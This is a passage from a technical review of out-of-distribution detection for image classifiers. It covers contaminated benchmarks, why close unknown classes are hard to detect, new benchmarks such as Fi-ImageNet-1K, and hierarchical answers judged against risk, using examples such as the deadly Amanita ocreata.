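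Balachandran applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of datasets. The rule flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns, which is a hard pair rather than a leak. Ordinary cross-dataset tests therefore seem free of this mistake, though the images can still have known objects in the background, which the rule isn't designed to find.

### Where does a known class end?

Long and colleagues, who built the IS-OOD benchmark, think it is a mistake to search for a clean set of unknowns. They compare the problem to the ancient paradox of the heap. Just as no single grain marks the point where a heap of sand stops being a heap, no precise amount of difference from the known classes makes an image OOD. They also object that filtering images by hand is laborious and can introduce the checkers' biases.

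The argument is strongest for classes that differ only slightly, such as the African elephant and the African bush elephant, and much weaker for incidental contamination. A zebra in a picture labelled "striped" is clearly a zebra, and anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label left it out. Some vagueness remains about how much of an object has to be visible, which is why NINCO excludes any image that shows even part of a known object.

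Strict definitions also settle many of the closer cases. For example, external ears distinguish a sea lion from an elephant seal, however similar the two look. Benchmark makers can also leave out unclear images. Bitterwolf and colleagues put the unclear share at no more than 6.7% in any dataset they audited. It may have been higher in SSB-easy, where cleaning seems to have removed about 76 more images than the 53.4% share of known objects accounts for. Even then, about four in five images had a clear answer.

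The share is lower when the images are difficult. In a study by Rozumnyi and colleagues, trained annotators examined 2,597 ImageNet images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Even with reverse image searches and suggestions from AI models, they left 980 (38%) unresolved.

Leaving out unclear images makes a test fairer, but it also removes some of the images closest to the boundary between known and unknown classes. A deployed detector will still receive such images, and its score on the cleaned test doesn't measure how well it handles them.

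## Why are close classes hard to detect, and how do the strongest models do?

Suppose we train a classifier on two dog breeds, the spotted dalmatian and the white Great Pyrenees. Both have drooping ears, and the classifier can tell them apart by spots alone, so it doesn't need to learn to use ear shape. We then test it on a Samoyed, another white dog, whose upright ears distinguish it from a Great Pyrenees. Because the classifier doesn't use ear shape, it labels the Samoyed "Great Pyrenees" with about the same confidence as it would a real one.

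MSP can't catch this mistake. Neither can a detector that measures distances between the network's features, if those features no longer contain information about ears.

### Which features survive training

Long and colleagues make this idea precise in their follow-up paper on "semantic difference space". We can describe each breed with two numbers, one for spots and one for upright ears. The dalmatian is (1, 0), the Great Pyrenees (0, 0) and the Samoyed (0, 1). If *μ*ᵢ is the centre of known class *i*, the semantic difference space contains every direction that we can build from the differences between known classes:

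*S* = span{*μ*₁ − *μ*₂, …, *μ*ₖ₋₁ − *μ*ₖ}

With these two breeds, *S* is just the spots direction. Long and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, training a linear classifier to convergence leaves no weight on any direction outside *S*. The Samoyed differs from the Great Pyrenees only in such a direction, so the classifier gives the same outputs for both. With *k* classes, *S* has at most *k* − 1 dimensions, so a classifier with few classes can miss many kinds of difference.

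They checked this with artificial four-dimensional data in which the four known classes differed in only two dimensions. When the unknown class differed only in the other two, three detectors had AUROCs of 50% to 52%. When it also differed in the dimensions that separate the known classes, the detectors reached 73% to 80%.

The theory fits real networks less neatly, because the proof for non-linear models assumes that the inputs vary independently, and pixels in a photograph don't. The experiments still support its main prediction. When Long and colleagues merged 100 dog breeds into one class, none of the 15 detectors they tried exceeded 53% on unfamiliar breeds.

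They also trained networks on DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in several styles. MSP detected new objects with an AUROC of 75.1% when the network had learned to name objects, but only 51.4% when it had learned to name styles. In separate tests, MSP detected quick line drawings with an AUROC of 80.4% and clip art with only 53.0%, although the first result suggests that a network trained on objects should be insensitive to any new style. The classifier recognised only 14.5% of objects in the line drawings, against 61.7% in clip art, so the drawings had evidently changed features it relied on.

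Feature loss also helps explain why distant classes are usually easier. A network trained only on dog breeds separated dogs from other kinds of object with an AUROC of 95.2%, presumably because an object such as an ice cream lacks the features of every breed. There are exceptions. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that a network trained on images from a single domain, such as medical scans, can discard the features that identify that domain. They report an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which ought to be easy to reject.

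### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the unknown class. The network was 95% accurate on the known classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

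They argue that a better score wouldn't fix this problem, because feature-based and confidence-based detectors don't test whether an image belongs to a new class. The first kind tests whether the image's features are unusual, and the second tests whether the classifier has low confidence in its chosen label. For example, the classifier may have low confidence on a photograph of several known objects because more than one label is correct. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

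Models can also be confident on unknown images. Li and colleagues give the example of the "striped" class in Textures, on which every method they tried was close to chance. Some of those images show zebras, which weakens the example.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier like the separability probe, to measure how much of the error comes from lost features. They call the oracle's remaining error (1 − AUROC) irreducible. On ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% for the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data.

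However, real detectors did much worse than the oracle. A large part of the gap came from irrelevant features, which vary between images but don't help separate the known classes from these particular unknowns. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis rose by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet networks. But they needed the unknown images to find those directions, and the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

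Feature loss only partly explains the difficulty for large classifiers. Long and colleagues' probe reached 96.8% on SSB-hard using the features of an ImageNet-1K network, so those features still contained most of the information needed to separate these close classes. The best of their ten detectors reached 77.2%. "Irreducible" is also a little strong, because the oracle is a linear rule applied to one layer, and a non-linear rule or an earlier layer might do better.

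Li and colleagues also tried several proposed remedies. One is to add an "anything else" class during training. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, but with unlimited training data that uncertainty disappears, even though there are just as many new classes.

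Balachandran responds to this argument but doesn't dispute it. In 19 tests without leaked classes, a classifier trained on labelled unknowns had AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no ordinary detector matched it. Balachandran thinks the two findings support each other, but notes that benchmark mistakes like the memo leak can be corrected.

The argument explains why no score can be reliable for every unknown class. Detectors can still be useful, because unknown images often have unusual features or get low-confidence predictions from the classifier. On NINCO, the best detector on the classifier EVA02-L has an AUROC of 96.7%. A harder test needs unknown images that look like ordinary examples of known classes.

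### Unknown classes inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues found such images in ImageNet-1K itself. Their benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1K, came out in September 2026 and consists of validation images that the original annotators mislabelled. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray".

They started from ReImageNet, a project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet-1K class. For each of these, the annotators had five sources of evidence:

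- a description by GPT-5.4, which could choose a known class or suggest another name
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original label
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the known classes that people often confuse with the original label

They then checked the images in three stages:

1. **Separate verdicts.** Two experienced annotators independently marked each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. For an OOD verdict, no known object could be visible anywhere, and the annotator had to propose a specific label.
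2. **Comparison.** If the two agreed, the verdict was final.
3. **Joint review.** A third annotator joined them for the disputed images. If all three couldn't agree, they marked the image as ambiguous and left it out.

This produced 655 OOD images from 522 classes. Another 962 images showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The checking was necessary because 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as "no ImageNet-1K class" contained a known object.

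The annotators classed 358 of the 655 images as fine-grained, meaning the true class is a close sibling of the original label. These include a tayra (a South American relative of the weasel) labelled "weasel" and a concert tuba labelled "French horn". The other 297 are broader mistakes, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

### How the strongest classifiers do

The table gives the FPR@95 of three networks, using the best of 21 detectors for each network and dataset. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K. EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study, was also trained on ImageNet-21K. DINOv3-7B has 6.7 billion parameters and learned its features from a huge collection of unlabeled images.

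| Unknown images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% | 38.4% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L removes about 72% of the errors on NINCO but only 19% of those on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers, and none got below 64.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped in all seven pairs of otherwise matching models, by 4.7 points on average.

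The choice of detector matters less than these gaps between datasets. On EVA02-L, MSP accepts 70.5% of the Fi-ImageNet-1K images, while the best detector, a version of Mahalanobis that first scales all feature vectors to the same length, accepts 65.0%.

Fi-ImageNet-1K stands out less on AUROC. EVA02-L's best AUROC on it is 84.2%, slightly better than the model's 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, an older test with ImageNet images. Its FPR@95 on IN1k-OOD, however, is only 48.2%. Contamination explains much of the low AUROC on IN1k-OOD, which rises to 91.3% on a cleaned sample.

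### A test made of people's mistakes

Fi-ImageNet-1K contains only images that someone mistook for a known class, so it measures how well detectors handle unknowns that people also find confusing. This is useful because a human reviewer may miss the same ones. However, the 65.0% doesn't estimate how often EVA02-L would accept an unfamiliar animal or instrument in practice. A random photograph of a tayra may be much easier to tell from a weasel than the one that fooled an annotator.

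This selection is fairer than ImageNet-O's, which relied on one network's mistakes, and it keeps the source of the images nearly constant.

Closeness in meaning is only part of the difficulty, because images can look alike even when their classes are not closely related. A picture of a cloudy sky, for example, can look like wool. With MCM, the version of MSP for vision-language models, the mean FPR@95 over eight models was 83.1% on the fine-grained images and still 75.6% on the others.

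Some of the errors may also come from the training labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 1.3% of the validation images are OOD. If the share is similar among the 1.2 million training images, about 16,000 of them show something outside the 1,000 classes. A network trained on tayras labelled "weasel" may well accept another tayra as a known class. This is like the memo leak, except that the unknown class is in the training data under another name.

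The small size of the dataset is a lesser problem. With 655 images, the standard error of an FPR@95 is at most 1/(2√655), or just under two points, so the 95% margin of error is at most 3.9 points. That is much smaller than the 48-point gap between NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1K on EVA02-L, but the 0.6-point difference between DINOv3-7B (64.4%) and EVA02-L (65.0%) is too small to show that DINOv3-7B is better. The margin also covers only sampling error, not the way the images were selected.

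### What happens when the model has the right names?

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, whose list of class names they could change without retraining anything. They used NegLabel's score with different sets of added names. Let *a*(*x*, *t*) be the exponential of the similarity between image *x* and name *t*, divided by 0.01. The score is the known names' share of the total:

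*s*(*x*) = Σ *a*(*x*, known names) / [Σ *a*(*x*, known names) + Σ *a*(*x*, added names)]

Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.15 to "gasket". If "weasel" is the only known name, adding the distant name "gasket" leaves the score at almost exactly 100%, so the detector accepts the image. If "tayra" is also added, with a similarity of 0.32, the difference of 0.02 makes its term e² (about 7.4) times as large as the one for "weasel". The score drops to 12%, and the detector rejects the image.

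The experiment compared several sources of added names. These are the mean FPR@95 figures over the eight models:

| Added names | Number of names | FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (best of seven other scores for each model) | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet words unlike the known classes | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories from EOE | 500 | 70.2% |
| Siblings of each known class, from GPT-5.4 | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
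| Siblings and WordNet words together | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
| The true labels of the unknown images | 522 | 13.8% |

To get the siblings, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to name 20 things per known class that are easily confused with that class in a photograph. Increasing the WordNet list from 5,000 to 10,000 words made the average result worse, so the siblings' advantage over WordNet isn't simply due to a longer list. A list of words unlike the known classes is likely to leave out "tayra".

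The last row shows that the models' features are often good enough to separate these images from the known classes. With the true labels, five of the eight models had an FPR@95 below 10%, and the best, SigLIP2-g, reached 6.0%. The oldest and smallest, CLIP-B/16, had 33.6%, so it may lack some of the features as well as the labels. The true labels in effect identify which differences matter, which is similar to Li and colleagues' finding about irrelevant features.

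In real use, however, nobody has those names. A developer who knew that tayras would turn up could add "tayra" to the list, leaving little to detect. Fort and colleagues had earlier given CLIP the names of the unknown classes, and *ClusterMine* points out that this makes the task much easier and that such names are rarely available. The list of 522 true labels is also unusually convenient because it has a name for every unknown image and no irrelevant names. A realistic list has to cover far more possibilities, and its extra names can also match known images. Using all the siblings from ten rounds of generation, about 74 per class, gave a slightly worse result (60.9%) than keeping 20 to 40.

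Even the 13.8% may be somewhat optimistic. The annotators kept only images they could name, with help from GPT-5.4 and an image search, and such images may be easier for other models to match with a name. The experiment used only vision-language models, so it doesn't test whether a classifier such as EVA02-L has the necessary features.

Without the true labels, even the strongest combination accepted about 51% of the unknown images. Sibling names help with close unknowns but can leave the detector poor at rejecting distant ones. On iNaturalist plants, the mean FPR@95 was 1.2% with WordNet words, 40.4% with siblings alone, and 5.2% with both.

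### What is unknown to a model trained on the web?

A vision-language model's training data probably included pictures of tayras with captions that name them. EVA02-L may have learned some of the 522 classes from ImageNet-21K. Images of these classes still count as OOD under the label-based definition.

Pretraining on the unknown classes can make them easier or harder to detect. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new last layer, for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used 30 other ImageNet classes as the unknowns. MSP had an AUROC of 95.8% when pretraining used class labels, but 69.4% with MoCo v2, which learns without labels. On iSUN scenes, which were unlike the pretraining images, the same two networks scored 88.5% and 87.2%.

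Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the features are arranged. Training with labels pulls each ImageNet class into a tight group, which tends to stay outside the regions for the CIFAR-10 classes. Training without labels leaves the images more scattered, so some fall inside those regions. They found the same weakness in CLIP. A network can therefore have useful information about a class and still confidently mislabel its images, especially if the detector uses only the final classification layer.

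Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that the label-based definition doesn't suit these models, because no one can verify which categories a model has never encountered when its training data are open-ended and often secret. They instead count an object as OOD if it is only loosely connected to the main subject of the image or has an unusual form. This avoids the problem of secret training data, but it changes the task. An ordinary chair in the corner of a picture could now be OOD, so the test measures how well a model handles awkward images of familiar things.

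In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a separate similarity threshold for each model. A model recognises a concept if the similarity between an image and the concept's name is above that threshold. They chose each threshold so that only about 5% of 2,000 reference images, from familiar datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-100, exceed it for any of the concept names. They then tested 37 models on 30,752 images, including fictional objects and culturally specific items. Every model recognised fewer than 80% of the images, and fewer than 60% of a harder subset of 14,285.

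Those results depend heavily on the images. About half came from web searches, and the initial check removed unusable files but not pictures of the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues then built the harder subset from images that a version of CLIP scored as having low similarity to their assigned name, which probably selects for wrong pictures as well as difficult ones. A low score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. In the example above, a photograph of a tayra could score higher for "tayra" than for "weasel" and still fall below a fixed threshold.

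The label-based definition still works for a wildlife survey with a fixed list of species, whether or not the network's pretraining data included an unlisted species such as the tayra. But to test whether a detector can flag something entirely new, researchers must control the pretraining data or use objects that didn't exist when the data were collected.

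## Should a near miss be judged by a yes-or-no question?

When a wildlife camera photographs a bird species that isn't on the classifier's list, "bird" is a more useful answer than "unknown", and much more useful than the name of the wrong species. AUROC measures only whether known images score higher than unknown ones, so a system that answers "bird" can get the same AUROC as one that answers "unknown". Linderman and colleagues therefore argue that flagging a close unknown as OOD is often not the best response, and that the classifier should give the most specific answer it can support.

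### Stopping partway down the tree

Their classifier arranges the known classes in a tree and works in four steps:

1. At every internal node, the network gives a probability to each branch below it.
2. The probability of any node is the product of the branch probabilities on the path from the root.
3. The class with the highest product becomes the provisional answer.
4. The classifier then follows the path from the root towards that class and compares each node's probability with a threshold. It stops at the deepest node that passes.

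Take a tree in which the known birds are robins and jays and the other known animals are dogs, and show the classifier a junco. It might give 98% to "animal" at the root, 95% to "bird" among the animals, and 60% to "robin" among the birds. The products are:

- animal: 0.98
- bird: 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93
- robin: 0.93 × 0.60 = 0.56

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier stops at "bird". This is correct because the answer for an unknown class should be its nearest ancestor in the tree of known classes. If the tree had no birds, the correct answer would be "animal".

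Hierarchy distance is the number of links between the answer and the correct node. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would go on to "robin", which is too specific and one link from "bird". With a threshold of 0.95, it would stop at "animal", which is too cautious and also one link from "bird".

The two mistakes get the same score by this measure, although a junco is an animal and not a robin. Answering "unknown" means stopping at the root, two links from the correct answer, so it scores worse than naming the wrong bird.

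Two other measures separate these cases. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, use them to give partial credit to models that answer in free text, for example with "conifer" for a Norway spruce. Hierarchical precision is the share of nodes on the path to the answer that are also on the path to the truth. Hierarchical recall is the share of nodes on the path to the truth that are also on the path to the answer. Both count the root and the final node. For the junco, with "bird" as the truth, they give:

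| Answer | Links from "bird" | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bird | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| robin | 1 | 75% | 100% |
| animal | 1 | 100% | 67% |
| the root ("unknown") | 2 | 100% | 33% |
| dalmatian | 3 | 50% | 67% |

False information lowers precision, and missing information lowers recall. The two scores are best reported separately. Their harmonic mean, which Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also define, is 86% for "robin" and 80% for "animal", so it again ranks the wrong species higher.

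### What stopping costs

In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, Linderman and colleagues' method placed 73% of unknown images at the right ancestor and 74% of known images in their exact class. When the method could not stop at an ancestor, its accuracy on known images was about 83%, but it gave every unknown image the name of a known class. Stopping therefore lowered accuracy on known images by about nine points but produced useful answers for most unknown ones.

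Many of the known images that lost their exact label got a vaguer one rather than a false one. In a version with a separate threshold for each node, stopping lowered accuracy on known images from 82.75% to 74.46% but barely changed their average hierarchy distance (0.4045 links without stopping and 0.4005 with it). The average held steady because misses became more common but smaller. They rose from 17% to 26% of answers, while the average distance per miss, calculated by dividing the overall average by the error rate, fell from 2.3 links to 1.6.

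The 73% is less impressive than it sounds, because 15 of the 17 unknown classes were coarse, meaning their correct answers were broad categories. The method could have reached 73% even if it had misplaced every image of the two fine-grained classes. Its mistakes on unknown images were usually too specific, such as "robin" for the junco.

The trade-off between accepting known images and rejecting unknown ones depends on the threshold. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) shows this by plotting the risk of error against coverage, a measure of how much information the answers contain. It also treats stopping at a broader class as useful for known classes. If a model is confident that a Labrador is a dog but unsure of the breed, "dog" is better than no answer.

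### From 73% to 8%

A later comparison gave much lower figures. *ProHOC* introduced a rival method that trains a separate network for each level of the tree. If the coarse network is confident that an image shows a cat but the fine one isn't confident about the breed, the image probably shows an unknown kind of cat. The method combines the networks' outputs into a probability for every node and picks the answer with the smallest expected hierarchy distance.

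The table shows how often each method chose exactly the right node, with every node counting equally.

| Dataset | Linderman, known | Linderman, unknown | ProHOC, known | ProHOC, unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet subset | 76.8% | 7.8% | 62.5% | 30.3% |
| iNaturalist19 species | 68.1% | 8.4% | 57.7% | 35.6% |
| Aircraft | 77.9% | 14.4% | 78.0% | 22.7% |

These results don't contradict the 73%, because the comparison used different trees and different thresholds. The comparison set the thresholds for Linderman's method to minimise the average distance over known and unknown classes. On the ImageNet subset, this left the method only three points less accurate on known images than an ordinary classifier, so it rarely stopped early.

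The choice of score also changes how large ProHOC's advantage looks. On the ImageNet subset, ProHOC is correct about four times as often as Linderman's method on unknown classes, but its accuracy on known classes is 14 points lower. When known and unknown classes are weighted equally, the two methods have similar average distances, 1.21 links for ProHOC and 1.28 for Linderman's method.

The two methods ranked in the opposite order in *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026), which applied them to unknown objects that a detector had located in photographs. Its tree has only two levels below the root "object", with 12 groups such as "animal" and "furniture" above 80 classes. When 60 of the classes were known, every unknown object belonged to a group with known members, so "object" was never the right answer. ProHOC's method still labelled most of the unknown objects "object" and was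 right only 17.8% of the time, against 45.4% for Linderman's and 49.5% for the paper's new method. The detector also missed some objects, and the new method found and correctly placed only 27% of all unknown objects.

Hierarchical accuracy depends as much on how the classes are split as on the method. On two standard splits of the same 80 classes, "object" is the correct answer for at least 90% of the unknown objects, so a method that always answered "object", the root of the hierarchy, would score very well. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (2025) also got a higher hierarchical accuracy on a random split of a larger dataset than on a standard split, where its best result was 29.9%. Reports of hierarchical accuracy should therefore include the score for always stopping at the root.

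### Learning from unlabelled unknowns

These methods train only on known classes. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, January 2026) adds a large set of unlabelled images that contains both known and unknown classes. A wildlife survey may have similar data, with thousands of unsorted photographs but only a few labelled ones per species.

Their system, SemiHOC, has a teacher model that labels the unsorted images and a student model that learns from those labels. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and both predict with ProHOC's method. Such systems normally keep only the labels in which the teacher is confident. This didn't work for unknown classes, because the teacher's confidence in an answer such as "unknown bird" was only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

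Wallin and colleagues made two changes. First, they let the teacher assign an image to a whole subtree when the probabilities inside it add up to more than 95%. A junco with 40% for "unknown bird", 35% for "robin" and 22% for "jay" gets the label "somewhere among the birds" (97%), which is correct whichever of the three is true. Second, they stopped adding labels at a node once its first wave of labels had passed, a rule they call age-gating. They had noticed that the teacher assigned most correct labels early in training, while a later wave put unknown images too deep in the tree.

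With 20 labelled images per class on iNaturalist19, SemiHOC's average distance was 0.69 links, with known and unknown classes weighted equally. A model trained on the same labels without the unsorted images averaged 0.76, and one trained on all the available labels averaged 0.71. On the other two datasets, SemiHOC was still worse than full labelling even with 50 labels per class, by 0.76 to 0.75 on birds and 1.12 to 1.05 on the ImageNet subset.

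The training images included unlabeled examples of the unknown classes used in the test. The test therefore suits a survey that keeps photographing the same unlisted species, but it doesn't show how SemiHOC would handle a species that first appears after training.

### A yes-or-no score for each level

Researchers can also keep the yes-or-no question and ask it several times. Fleischmann and colleagues, who introduced the training method TernaryMixOE, proposed "hierarchical" versions of AUROC and FPR@95. These are the ordinary scores, calculated separately for the classes removed at each level of the tree, so they give no partial credit despite the name.

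Their second proposal separates relevant unknowns from irrelevant ones. If a system looks for aircraft in satellite images, an unfamiliar aircraft and a piece of jetway are both unknown, but only the aircraft deserves an analyst's attention. The detector therefore needs two thresholds. It labels images that score above the upper one as known aircraft, those between the two as unfamiliar aircraft, and those below the lower one as something else. "Semantic vs. true" AUROC measures how well the scores separate unfamiliar aircraft from images of other things.

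The table gives AUROCs averaged over several splits of the aircraft dataset. For the last column, the irrelevant images were dogs, cars and scenes.

| Training | Manufacturer removed | Family removed | Variant removed | All unknown aircraft | Semantic vs. true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 88.4% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 88.4% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 84.2% | 100.0% |
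| MixOE-Cut | 94.9% | 90.5% | 79.3% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| TernaryMixOE | 93.6% | 88.8% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

All four use MSP as the score. TernaryMixOE extends MixOE-Cut, a version of the method from *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, by also mixing pairs of known images. TernaryMixOE has a lower pooled AUROC than MixOE-Cut but a higher AUROC at the finest level, where its FPR@95 is also lower (50% against 59%).

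Outlier exposure perfectly separates unfamiliar aircraft from dogs, cars and scenes, but it is the worst of the four methods at telling unfamiliar aircraft from known ones. The perfect score probably overstates the method's ability, because its training outliers came from ImageNet, which has many pictures of dogs and cars.

### Edible and deadly in one genus

The best argument for a yes-or-no question is that many systems can only accept the classifier's label or pass the image to a person, so a partly correct answer changes nothing. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková et al., 2024), a benchmark of fungus photographs from Denmark, treats the detection of new species this way. Its detector first decides whether an image shows a known species and is therefore suitable for the ordinary classifier. The best baseline reached an AUROC of 83.9%.

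AUROC also needs neither the threshold nor the class tree that a hierarchical score depends on. The tree may not match what is visible in the images. In one ImageNet hierarchy based on WordNet, *ProHOC* found that "laptop" was nine links from "computer keyboard". If laptops were unknown, a model that put them near keyboards would get a poor score for a sensible answer. Rearranging the tree, as *ProHOC* did, changes the score even if every answer stays the same.

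A more serious problem is that a taxonomy may not match the risk, as mushrooms show. *Amanita velosa* is a prized edible species and *Amanita ocreata* is deadly. Both appear in California in spring and grow with oaks, and an untrained person could confuse them (Bever, Adams and colleagues, 2020, *Lateral flow immunoassay (LFIA) for the detection of lethal amatoxins from mushrooms*). If *A. ocreata* is the unknown species, the correct answer is "*Amanita*". The answer "*Amanita velosa*" is only one link away, so it is the smallest possible error by hierarchy distance, even though it could be fatal.

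A more cautious answer that names only the genus would not settle whether the mushroom is safe either. Bever and colleagues note that every genus with poisonous mushrooms also has edible ones. Dangerous lookalikes can also belong to different genera. *Classification of mushrooms based on AWPF-ResNet18* gives the example of the edible *Cantharellus albovenosus* and the toxic *Omphalotus olearius*. A model that relies on appearance could confidently place the toxic one in the wrong genus.

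Picek and colleagues instead propose a score based on consequences. Mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one carries a penalty of 100, the reverse carries a penalty of 1, and any other confusion carries none. If *p* is the probability that a mushroom is poisonous, calling it edible has an expected penalty of 100*p* and calling it poisonous has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. So "edible" is the better answer only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%. Confusing two poisonous species carries no penalty, however distantly related they are.

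A partial answer is therefore useful when everything below the node calls for the same action. ProHOC's example is a self-driving car that meets a unicycle. Many parts of the car's software treat bicycles, scooters and mopeds alike, so "slow-moving vehicle" is enough for them to respond properly. For someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, "*Amanita*" has to count as a refusal to answer, because the genus includes both edible and deadly species.
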